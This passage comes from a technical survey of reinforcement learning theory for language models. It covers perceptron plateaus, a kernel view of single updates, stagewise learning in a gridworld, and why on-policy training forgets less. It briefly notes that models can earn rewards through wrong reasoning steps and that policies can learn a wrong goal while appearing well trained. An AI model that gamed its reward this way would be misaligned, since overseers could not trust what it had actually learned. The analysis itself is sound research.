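| 0.2 | 56% | 0.1% | 510,000 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.4% | 670,000 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 6% | 750,000 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 16% | 760,000 |

The student spends two thirds of this time improving from 50% to 56% accuracy on single decisions, which barely affects the reward. Tabular theory also predicts this slow start when success rates are low. Here, however, the number of episodes is proportional to D even though there are infinitely many possible inputs, a setting in which a tabular policy would learn nothing.

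### Penalties and lax rewards

A developer might try to shorten the plateau by penalizing failed episodes. Let η₁ be the learning rate times the reward for success and η₂ the learning rate times the penalty for failure. With Q held at 1, the two equations combine into

dρ/dα = (η₁ + η₂)(1 − ρ²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − ρ[η₁²P^T + η₂²(1 − P^T)]/(2T)

The first term is the learning signal, which turns the student towards the teacher. The second is the effect of noise, the random changes to the weights that tend to turn the student away. A penalty strengthens the signal in proportion to its size, but it also adds noise that grows with the square of its size. This noise arises in every failed episode, and nearly all episodes fail at the start.

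Patel and colleagues found different phases depending on the size of the penalty. With T = 13, η₁ = 1 and a penalty of η₂ = 0.1, the equation has one resting point, at ρ ≈ 0.96, and every student reaches it. Raising the penalty to η₂ = 0.3 keeps that resting point but adds a second stable one at ρ ≈ 0.055, where the student gets 52% of decisions right. A randomly initialized student starts near ρ = 0 and very probably gets stuck there. Patel and colleagues call this phase "hybrid-hard". With η₂ = 1, only a poor resting point remains. The hybrid-hard phase shrinks when episodes are shorter and disappears if T is small enough. Learning becomes very slow just below the penalty at which the hybrid-hard phase begins, so only small penalties save time overall.

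The formula also suggests why subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, is safer than a fixed penalty. If η₁ + η₂ = 1, the signal is fixed and the noise is smallest when η₂ equals the success rate P^T. A fixed penalty of 0.3 is far above that rate at the start of training, whereas GRPO's group mean rises with the success rate.

Noise also limits the final accuracy. Even without a penalty, the student in the table levels off at ρ ≈ 0.95, where it gets all 12 decisions right only 29% of the time. The learning rate that makes ρ rise fastest is

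η = T(1 − ρ²)/(√(2π)·ρP)

which falls to zero as the student approaches the teacher. Patel and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate during training for this reason. They also derive the best schedule for episode length, which starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves.

Another way to shorten the plateau is to reward the student for getting at least n of its T decisions right. When T is 13, an untrained student gets every decision right once in 8,192 episodes, but gets at least 11 right 92 times as often. Learning starts sooner under this rule, but the student ends up less accurate. The rule rewards some wrong decisions, and once the student is fairly good, it rewards almost every episode, so the reward no longer separates better decisions from worse ones.

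Patel and colleagues tested this trade-off on two video games with agents that learned from pixels. In a modified Bossfight, the agent had to dodge projectiles for 100 steps. Agents trained with four lives learned faster than those trained with one, but the one-life agents eventually did better when both played with one life. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward learned more slowly. The agents with the longest episodes had not overtaken the others when training ended, so the Pong experiment supports only the claim about learning speed.

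### When inputs depend on earlier decisions

In the RL perceptron, the student's decisions affect its reward but not its inputs, which always come from the same distribution. This is a large simplification for a language model, where each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one.

As a result, an early mistake can't make later decisions harder, and the student can't recover from a mistake, so the probability of a perfect episode is P^T. The student also always receives the inputs it most needs to learn from. This avoids the problem that the distribution mismatch coefficient measures, in which a policy rarely reaches the states where it could improve.

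In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) compared training with and without feedback from a network's outputs to its next inputs. They trained two identical recurrent networks of 100 neurons to push a moving mass to a target, given only the mass's position. One network controlled the mass during training, so its outputs determined its next inputs. The other learned to copy a trained controller's responses to random inputs. Both ended with similar behaviour, but partway through training the copying network suddenly became much worse at controlling the mass, although its training loss barely reflected the decline. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback, because the two networks also had different objectives.

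For a linear version of the network that controls the mass, Ger and Barak describe the joint behaviour of network and environment with four overlaps between weight vectors. Tracking a few overlaps can therefore still work when outputs affect inputs. However, the full network's weight updates don't translate exactly into updates of the four overlaps, so their account of learning is approximate, whereas Patel and colleagues derive an exact trajectory.

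Other successors keep the exact solution but omit the feedback. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an agent one input per episode and reward it for choosing a number close to a target. They solve the average dynamics of REINFORCE with its original gradient. If the inputs carry no information and the reward is negligible except close to the target, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance from the target. Increasing that distance from three to six target widths makes learning take about 100,000 times as long.

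Variation between inputs can remove this obstacle. Suppose the right action differs from input to input, and the agent adjusts both its average action and its response to each feature. At first, its responses to the features move away from their correct values, which makes its actions more scattered relative to the target. More of them then earn a reward by luck, and those rewards move the average towards its correct value. With enough variation, learning time grows only with the cube of the distance. But if the agent is also penalised for acting, it can learn to do almost nothing, much as a penalty traps the student in the RL perceptron.

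*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) extends exact solutions to whole sequences of actions. The agent still chooses the whole sequence after seeing one description of the target's path, so its actions don't affect what it sees.

Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, come closest to providing the missing piece. They derive an equation for how the distribution of visited states changes with each gradient step, and show that five time-dependent quantities are enough to describe that change, up to an error term. Their theory covers a one-dimensional state and very wide two-layer networks, approximated as linear in their weights. They tested it on a toy control task.

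*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats a language model's reasoning as a sequence of choices between simple tasks, each of which produces the next token from the text so far. As in the RL perceptron, only the final outcome earns a reward, but here each choice affects later inputs. The paper calculates the average learning signal for each step and proves that training can fail on very simple combinations of tasks if the starting model is poor. It also notes that a model could keep earning rewards while relying on wrong intermediate steps.

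### One update in a language model

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studies how a single update changes a full language model. Let c be a context, meaning a prompt plus the tokens so far. The network maps c to a list of features φ(c). A final matrix W, which Tomihari calls the classifier, maps these features to a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

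Suppose the model samples an answer whose l-th token follows context c_l. To first order in the step size, the average change in the model's output at any other context c′ is

Δ log π(· | c′) ≈ η · E[ r · Σ_l T K(c′, c_l) d_l ]

with a further average over the training prompts. Reading the formula from right to left gives the steps by which reward in one place changes behaviour in another:

1. The vector d_l has a 1 for the sampled token, minus the model's current probability for every token. It raises the sampled token's score and lowers the others.
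2. The kernel K(c′, c_l) carries this push from the training context to c′. It is a matrix, so a push on one token can also affect a different token.
3. T subtracts the average push under the current policy at c′, which keeps the probabilities there summing to one.
4. The reward r, which includes the KL penalty, sets the direction and size of the push.

The formula follows from the chain rule. The update moves the parameters along the policy gradient, and the kernel is the product of the derivatives of the scores at c′ and at c_l with respect to the parameters. Ren and Sutherland had already derived a similar decomposition for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the current policy also determines which answers appear in the average.

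Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. The *representation component* comes from changes to W and equals φ(c′)·φ(c_l) times the identity matrix. Through it, pushing a token up or down in one context affects the same token in other contexts, by an amount that depends only on how similar the features are. The *gradient component* comes from changes to the rest of the network. It can connect different tokens, and its formula explicitly includes W.

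### Why confidence might rise

Tomihari proves that if all feature vectors have nonnegative inner products, the representation component of rewarding a sampled token never raises any other token's log-probability by more than the sampled token's, in any context. A reward for "seven" after one sum therefore also pushes towards "seven" after other sums, whatever their answers. The condition seems plausible, because across 500 prompts the average cosine similarity between feature vectors was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04. These figures cover only the ends of prompts, not contexts in the middle of an answer.

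Tomihari argues that positive rewards will make the model more confident, because they reinforce tokens to which it already assigns high probability. But adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average update, so giving every answer the same positive reward would not raise confidence, however similar the features are. Confidence can rise only if rewards differ between answers or random drift from small samples builds up.

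Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers and then trained it with GRPO, using another model's ratings as the reward. Over six passes through the data, the model became more confident, as shown by a steady fall in the entropy of the first token, and its answers became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's lead over the starting model narrowed when each was scored on the best of several answers, which suggests that part of the gain came from more often producing answers the starting model could already produce.

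To test whether highly rewarded answers cause the fall in entropy, Tomihari split the data by reward and trained on each part for one pass. The first-token entropy was 1.5 for the high-reward part and 2.4 for the low-reward part. This fits the prediction, though the comparison would be stronger with each part's entropy before training. None of these results show that similar features are responsible, because the policy gradient also makes a tabular policy more confident, and a tabular policy has no shared features.

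### Training the classifier first

If the representation component has mostly the same effect on every prompt, the model must rely on the gradient component, which depends on W, to learn different things about different prompts. Tomihari found that W completed its share of the total change earlier in training than any other part of the network. He therefore proposed *classifier-first reinforcement learning*, which trains only W in the first stage and the whole network as usual in the second.

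The first stage barely improved the reward. Over three runs of each method, the reward rose faster at the start of the second stage than in standard training. Replacing GRPO with a related algorithm, RLOO, gave similar results. The method uses an additional pass through the data.

The cause of the speed-up is unclear. In supervised fine-tuning, training the classifier first helps by protecting the network's features from unnecessary change, but here the features changed about as much as in standard training. The average size of W's rows stayed almost the same. The largest changes were in the rows for structural tokens, such as the end-of-text marker and the word "Appendix", and Tomihari suggests that these changes make the gradient component more useful. Another possibility is that the different end-of-text score may change the length of the answers, which affects the rewards some models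 give. Comparing answer lengths under the two methods would help distinguish these explanations.

### Predicting a whole run

The RL perceptron and Tomihari's decomposition describe the same process at different scales. In the perceptron, an update on input x changes the student's weighted sum at x′ in proportion to x·x′/D. Because this kernel never changes, we can add up the effects of successive updates over a whole run and predict plateaus, traps and final accuracy.

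Tomihari's formula is accurate for a small step, but each update to a language model changes the kernel, so predicting a run of thousands of steps would require the kernel at every step. Even one kernel is difficult to compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the supervised version to models that refuse harmless requests, calls direct computation infeasible at seven billion parameters. At that size, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the derivatives for a single context would fill a matrix of 350 trillion numbers.

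Predictions over longer periods may still be possible if the kernel changes slowly. In very wide networks with small learning rates, the kernel stays almost constant, which is why Tiwari and colleagues can treat their networks as linear. Patel and colleagues object that networks in this regime don't learn new features, which matter for generalizing from inputs with many dimensions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a weaker condition, that the relative influence of inputs on one another stays roughly the same even if the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland found this in supervised fine-tuning of language models. According to the paper, it is a reasonable hypothesis for training after pretraining, which takes far fewer steps.

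Classifier-first training, by contrast, depends on a short first stage changing the kernel enough to speed up the second. A direct test would take a few hundred pairs of prompts and measure, before and during reinforcement learning, how much training on one prompt changes the network's behaviour on the other. It would then check whether the early measurements predict the untrained prompts on which behaviour later changes.

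## A Bayesian account of the stages in which policies develop

Reinforcement learning often advances in stages. The expected reward stays level for a long time, rises sharply, and levels off again. The RL perceptron reproduces such a plateau, but only for a one-layer student. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues look for a more general explanation in *singular learning theory*. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

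The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings, the *prior*, and uses data to update it to a new distribution, the *posterior*. Gradient descent instead follows a path through the parameters. A stage is a period in which the posterior concentrates on one kind of policy. To apply this to reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues first had to define a posterior for data that depend on the policy.

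### Data that score only one policy

In ordinary Bayesian learning, every candidate w assigns a probability, called its likelihood, to the same fixed data, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood. In reinforcement learning, the data are *trajectories*, records of what the agent observed and did in an episode. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and an answer.

To turn rewards into probabilities, Elliott and colleagues borrow a device from control theory and make probability proportional to e^(−cost). Let R(w) be the expected reward of policy w and R_max the highest expected reward of any available policy. The *regret* of w is G(w) = R_max − R(w), which differs from regret in online learning. The cost of a trajectory τ with reward r(τ) is g(τ) = R_max − r(τ), so a policy's regret is the average cost of its trajectories.

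Trajectories sampled from one policy now define a likelihood only for that policy. In the two-answer example, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. Ten samples from the policy with a success rate of 0.2 typically include eight wrong answers, so their average loss is 0.8, which matches that policy's regret. A policy with a success rate of 0.9 has a regret of 0.1, but the same ten samples don't estimate it, because their average loss is still 0.8. Without a likelihood for the other policies, we cannot use Bayes' rule to compare them.

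### Reweighting the trajectories

Elliott and colleagues solve this with importance weights:

1. Store each trajectory τᵢ together with the policy wᵢ that produced it.
2. Compute its cost, g(τᵢ).
3. For each candidate w, multiply that cost by the trajectory's importance weight, which corrects for its having come from wᵢ instead of w.
4. Average the results over all n trajectories to get an estimated regret, Gₙ(w).
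5. Define the posterior as proportional to φ(w)·e^(−nβGₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and β sets how strongly the data count.

The environment's probabilities cancel out of the importance weight, leaving a product of ratios of action probabilities. The learner can compute this product without a model of the environment.

In the example, each wrong answer has weight (1 − p)/0.8 for a candidate with success rate p. Eight wrong answers out of ten then give Gₙ = 1 − p, which equals the candidate's regret. With β = 1 and a uniform prior over p, the posterior average of p is 0.9.

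Like any importance-weighted average, Gₙ(w) is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a single dataset, especially about behaviour that has not yet appeared. Suppose there are a thousand possible wrong answers and the samples contain eight of them. A candidate that always gives a different wrong answer has a weight of zero on all eight, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as that of a perfect policy. More samples correct this only once they include that answer, so coverage matters for the Bayesian learner too.

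### When a complex policy overtakes a simple one

To find where the posterior concentrates, we add up φ(w)·e^(−nβGₙ(w)) over a region U of the parameter space. The negative logarithm of that total is the region's *free energy*, and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The main theorem gives, for β = 1,

Fₙ(U) ≈ nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n

where w₀ is a policy with the lowest regret in the region, and the omitted terms grow more slowly than log n. The number λ is the *local learning coefficient*. The volume of parameters near w₀ whose regret is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. With a single parameter and a regret of w², λ is 1/2. With a regret of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, it is 1/4. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, and Elliott and colleagues use it as a measure of how simple a policy is.

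Suppose a complex policy has less regret than a simple one by δG, and a higher coefficient by δλ. The posterior favours the simple policy until the number of trajectories reaches n*, where

n*/log n* = δλ/δG

The switch is abrupt because posterior probability depends exponentially on free energy. If gradient descent behaves similarly, regret should fall in sudden steps, and λ should rise at each step.

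The theorem requires optimal policies to earn the best possible return every time, not just on average. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. If outcomes are partly random, two equally good policies can have different estimated regrets. Multiplied by n, that difference grows like √n, faster than the log n term the theorem is meant to isolate. Text generation can satisfy the requirement because appending a token is deterministic, but an agent whose tools return unpredictable results may violate it.

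The formula needs a further condition on a plateau, because the policies there are not optimal. As a policy's regret approaches that of w₀, the average squared difference between its reweighted costs and those of w₀ must shrink at least in proportion to the gap in regret. Elliott and colleagues derive this condition for optimal policies, given a bound on the importance weights, but note that it needs checking at other minima. The formula is therefore better supported for the last stage of training than for earlier ones, and explaining a transition requires it to hold for the stages both before and after.

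### Three phases in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. Reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1), so shorter paths earn more. The cheese is placed at random in a share α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. In the main setting, γ is 0.98 and α is 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner about 40% of the time. The policy is a convolutional network trained with REINFORCE. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

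They estimated complexity in 25 runs that differed only in their random seeds, and 23 of the runs went through all three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
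| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose, as predicted. To see how common the phases are, the researchers also ran 14 or 15 seeds at each of 12 combinations of α and γ. Phase 1 always appeared early. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

The estimate of λ is cruder than the definition, which concerns tiny losses. The researchers add noise to a trained network's weights, pull the weights back towards their trained values and towards low regret, and multiply the average rise in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 329 means that regret rose by 0.33 on average. The best possible return in this setting is about 0.86, so the perturbed networks had lost more than a third of their performance. The estimate also cannot exceed 1,000 times the policy's return, so better policies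 can have higher estimates. However, this limit less than triples between phases 1 and 3, while the estimate rises almost twelvefold.

Other checks also suggest that the estimate does more than restate regret. When the researchers measured it only on episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the phase 2 and phase 3 policies perform equally well, it was much noisier but often still jumped or changed direction at the transition. The estimate also fell during phase 3 while the policy barely changed, so the network kept reorganizing after its behaviour had settled. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), this decline was almost steady across ten runs.

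### Policies that depend on earlier trajectories

The theory takes the sequence of sampling policies w₁, …, wₙ as given and treats the trajectories as independent. To connect the theory to training, Elliott and colleagues propose using the successive policies of a training run as that sequence. But each of those policies depends on the trajectories sampled before it.

In the two-answer example, a batch with no right answers leaves the model unchanged under the plain policy gradient. If the second policy differs from the first, the first batch must therefore have contained a right answer. Given the sequence of policies, the earlier trajectories are no longer ordinary samples from those policies, and the estimated regret is no longer correct on average.

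A martingale argument, like Farina and Perdomo's for retraining, might fix part of this problem by replacing the assumption of independence. Each trajectory is a fresh draw from the current policy, so for any fixed candidate the estimate is still correct on average over whole training runs. The appendix uses Lyapunov's central limit theorem, which allows the trajectories to come from different distributions but requires them to be independent.

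The appendix also assumes that the sampling policies converge to one fixed policy that is not optimal. An optimal policy in the gridworld never takes a wrong turn, so the importance weight of a trajectory with a wrong turn would have zero in its denominator. A successful run approaches an optimal policy, so the proof applies more readily to a learner trained on data from another, imperfect policy than to one that improves by training on its own data.

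### Weights that multiply along a trajectory

The importance weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per action, so small differences between policies compound. If a candidate gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1.01 times as high as the sampling policy did, the answer's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is instead 0.99 times as high, the weight is about 0.00004.

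Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in practice, but the noise still grows exponentially with length. Under the sampling policy, the ratio at each token averages 1. If its standard deviation is 0.1 in every context, the average squared weight of a T-token answer is 1.01ᵀ. Dividing the number of samples by this figure gives a common measure of effective sample size. For a million answers, the effective sample size is about 48 at 1,000 tokens and about 530,000 at 64 steps, the length of a rollout in the gridworld.

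The proof that optimal policies meet the variance condition assumes that the weights near them stay below some constant M. A theorem about the limit of unlimited data holds for any fixed M, but a larger M can mean that more data is needed before the limit is a good approximation. For long answers, M could be extremely large.

The gridworld experiment does not test the reweighting, because training and the estimates of λ both used trajectories sampled from the current policy, whose importance weights are all 1. The results support the link between stages and complexity, but they do not show that the posterior can be used with data from older policies.

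### From the posterior to gradient descent

Elliott and colleagues prove one link between the posterior and ordinary training. The gradient of the estimated regret Gₙ is, up to sign, the policy gradient for off-policy data with importance weights, so both kinds of learning use the same objective. Their experiment also shows a qualitative resemblance, with regret and complexity changing in the predicted directions. It is still a conjecture that gradient descent moves between stages because the posterior would, and they describe the relationship between the two as an open problem.

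REINFORCE may behave differently from the posterior because it takes small steps from its current parameters and uses each batch once, while the posterior compares all parameter settings at once and uses every past trajectory. The theorem also does not cover the network in the experiment. The network's ReLU units are not smooth enough for the proof, and it cannot represent an optimal policy because its softmax output, with finite weights, always gives wrong moves a nonzero probability.

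The formula for n* allows a rough check of the timing. A mouse in phase 2 misses the cheese in about 71% of the episodes with random placement, which gives it a regret of about 0.37 in the main setting. The estimates of λ for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 203. With β = 1, the posterior should therefore switch to phase 3 after about 4,600 trajectories. Each gradient step used 9,600 parallel environments, and in the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse was still in phase 2 after 2,000 steps, or some 19 million trajectories. Lowering β to 0.0005 or less would remove the discrepancy. The theory does not fix β, but if β is chosen to match the observed timing, that timing is no longer a prediction.

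The way timing varies between settings also fits only in part. The number of gradient steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2 closely follows

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Elliott and colleagues expect a lower γ and a higher α to strengthen the incentive to leave phase 1. A larger gain in reward should make the transition happen earlier. Lowering γ has this effect, but raising α delays the transition.

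A policy that has learned the wrong goal can look perfectly trained, as a mouse in phase 2 does as long as the cheese is in the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training can stop at such a policy because it is simpler than the intended one and there is too little data to outweigh that advantage. In the gridworld, the difficulty of finding a better policy by small steps seems a more likely explanation than a shortage of data.

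An intervention in the follow-up supports the same conclusion. Elliott and colleagues removed two small groups of starting positions from training, chosen because λ was already unusually sensitive to them in phase 1. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse is on the left wall. The other is its mirror image, with the cheese just below the corner and the mouse in the top row. Without these positions, 67 of 100 runs reached phase 3, compared with 96 of 105 in ordinary training and 89 of 100 when the researchers removed similar positions around the opposite corner. A simpler explanation is that these positions make the cheese easier to find by chance, since a mouse heading for the corner from one of them needs only one unusual move to reach the cheese.

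## Why training on current outputs keeps a model close to where it started

Many different answers can pass a right-or-wrong check, and a policy that mixes the passing answers in any proportions earns full reward. The reward also doesn't penalise *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of skills that the training prompts never use. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found much less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They argue that, among all the policies that solve the new task, training on current outputs favours the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence.

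### The argument by alternating projections

Shenfeld and colleagues treat each round of training as two projections, each of which finds the nearest member of a set:

1. Among all distributions that always give right answers, find the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π_t), and call it q_t.
2. Among all policies the model can represent, find the one with the smallest KL(q_t ‖ π). This is π_{t+1}.

Exact rejection sampling has an expectation step, which conditions the current policy on its output passing, and a maximization step, which fits the model to the accepted outputs. A policy gradient step moves the model slightly towards that fit. By the theorem, repeating the expectation and maximization steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) among the representable policies that are always right.

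Suppose a model gives right answer A with probability 0.15, right answer B with probability 0.05 and wrong answer C with probability 0.8. These four policies all earn full reward:

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original odds of 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

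Exact projections reach the first policy in one round. Supervised fine-tuning fits the model to its examples, so an annotator who always writes B would move the model to the last policy.

The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs and an exponential family of policies, meaning policies that reweight a base distribution using a fixed list of features. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The theorem also assumes that every policy in the family gives every output some probability, and that at least one policy produces only right outputs. These two assumptions conflict if any output is wrong, so the family has to include policies that training approaches but never reaches.

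A more serious problem is that the plain policy gradient doesn't fit the accepted outputs exactly before sampling again. In a tabular policy, its small steps favour the more common right answer, so A is about 38 times as likely as B when the success rate reaches 99%, and the policy eventually approaches "always A". The theorem allows imperfect fits if their errors have a finite sum, but one imperfect fit in the first round could change the odds between A and B, and later exact fits would preserve that change. The natural policy gradient ends at 3 to 1 because it multiplies the probabilities of both right answers by the same factor. In this example, the plain policy gradient stays fairly close to the starting model but doesn't find the closest solution.

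### Which divergence predicts forgetting

The theorem concerns the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained policy's outputs. In the experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's outputs. The forward divergence is infinite for all four policies in the table because they never output C.

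We can still compare policies with the same success rate below 100%. If training raises the success rate from z to α, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the forward divergence into

z ln(z/α) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − α)) + z·K_right + (1 − z)·K_wrong

K_right is the divergence between the old and new distributions within the right answers, and K_wrong is the divergence within the wrong ones. Both are zero if the relative odds of the answers within each group stay the same, so the same policy is closest under either direction of KL.

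In the example, raising the success rate to 99% adds 3.19 to the forward divergence, even if the odds between A and B stay the same. Changing those odds to 38 to 1 adds only 0.08 more, while giving B in 99% of right answers adds 0.58. Most of the forward divergence therefore comes from becoming more accurate rather than from the choice between right answers.

*Denser ≠ Better* applies this formula to on-policy self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own samples to match a teacher's probabilities. A teacher that changes the relative odds adds divergence even though the data are on-policy. The paper assumes without proof that this extra divergence causes extra forgetting.

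### The forgetting experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm. The reinforcement learning used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. Stronger language models wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry.

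The experiments covered many learning rates and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. Reinforcement learning left the earlier skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning matched it on the new task only when earlier skills declined sharply, and the decline was steepest for mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

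To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and trained it to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many policies could earn full reward. They measured forgetting by the network's loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures. A quadratic function of the forward KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse divergence and at most 58% for any measure of change in the weights or activations. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

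Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when it had suitable labels. Shenfeld and colleagues drew labels from the distribution closest to the starting network's among those that are always correct. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the policy gradient only approximates the closest solution. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

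They then tested whether the advantage came from on-policy data or from pushing down wrong answers, using four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns only from right answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed data from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers |

At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, forgot less and stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence. They behaved much like each other, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the source of the training data explains the difference, at least on one task, though SimPO also has a different loss from the other methods.

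### How fresh the data must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks, because fine-tuning often erodes safety training. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, were:

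| Trained task | Supervised: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to how much the models forgot, except for Llama models trained on instructions. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason the models forgot so little.

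Their explanation starts from a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the ideal policy and π is the model's policy. This penalizes the model for missing anything π* does, so one might expect it to preserve old skills. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which allows the policy to concentrate on one part of π*.

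Chen and colleagues simulated the forward and reverse versions with bell curves, using one peak of π* for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had a single peak, the forward version did forget less. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 in the forward version and 0.70 in the reverse version.

The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one some distance from the new task. The reverse version moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact. The forward version took probability away from the old peak, and its overlap fell by 0.12, because its training data came only from the new peak and didn't reward the model for keeping the old one. When the new task was further away, the reverse version began to forget too. The simulation puts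 old and new knowledge in one distribution of outputs, whereas a language model's old skills mostly concern prompts outside the new task.

Chen and colleagues next tested how often the data need refreshing. They fine-tuned models on correct answers generated by the initial model, and forgetting was severe. When they generated new answers at the start of every epoch, as in repeated rejection sampling, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

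The projection argument doesn't predict that training on the initial model's correct answers would fail, since these answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model. When the one-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when it trained on a stronger model's answers and 0.3 points when it trained with GRPO.

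This may be because the sample is finite. Once every answer passes, training on fresh samples no longer pushes the model in any direction on average, but training on a fixed set of answers keeps pushing it towards those answers. With a lower learning rate, training on the initial model's answers caused less forgetting, but accuracy on the trained task lagged even after ten epochs.

Data from another model can also work if the starting model already assigns them a fairly high probability. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Learning Novel Tasks Stably*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which it could not do at all before. All three methods below used the same learning rate. The last column gives accuracy at locating described objects in images, which was 88.8% before training.

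| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the correct orderings | 2,738 | 62% | 76.2% |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4% |
| Supervised, on right answers from the GRPO-trained model | 10,674 | 66% | 88.8% |

The third method never sampled from the model it was training, so live sampling isn't necessary once another run has found suitable answers. The comparison with the first method is harder to interpret because that method trained on bare lists of numbers. The model then often answered object-location questions with lists of numbers too, so part of its loss may come from the format of its answers.

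### Searching a smaller set of policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers a different explanation for the advantage of online training, in which the model generates new outputs for scoring. The explanation concerns performance on the trained task when the reward comes from human comparisons. Developers can train the model online against a reward model fitted to the comparisons, or fit the model to the comparisons directly with DPO, an offline method.

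Neither training a reward model nor generating outputs adds information to the comparisons. The paper proves that the two approaches have the same solutions if optimization is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. The log-probability a policy gives an answer defines a reward, so maximum likelihood finds the same best fit whether the reward is written as a separate model or as a policy.

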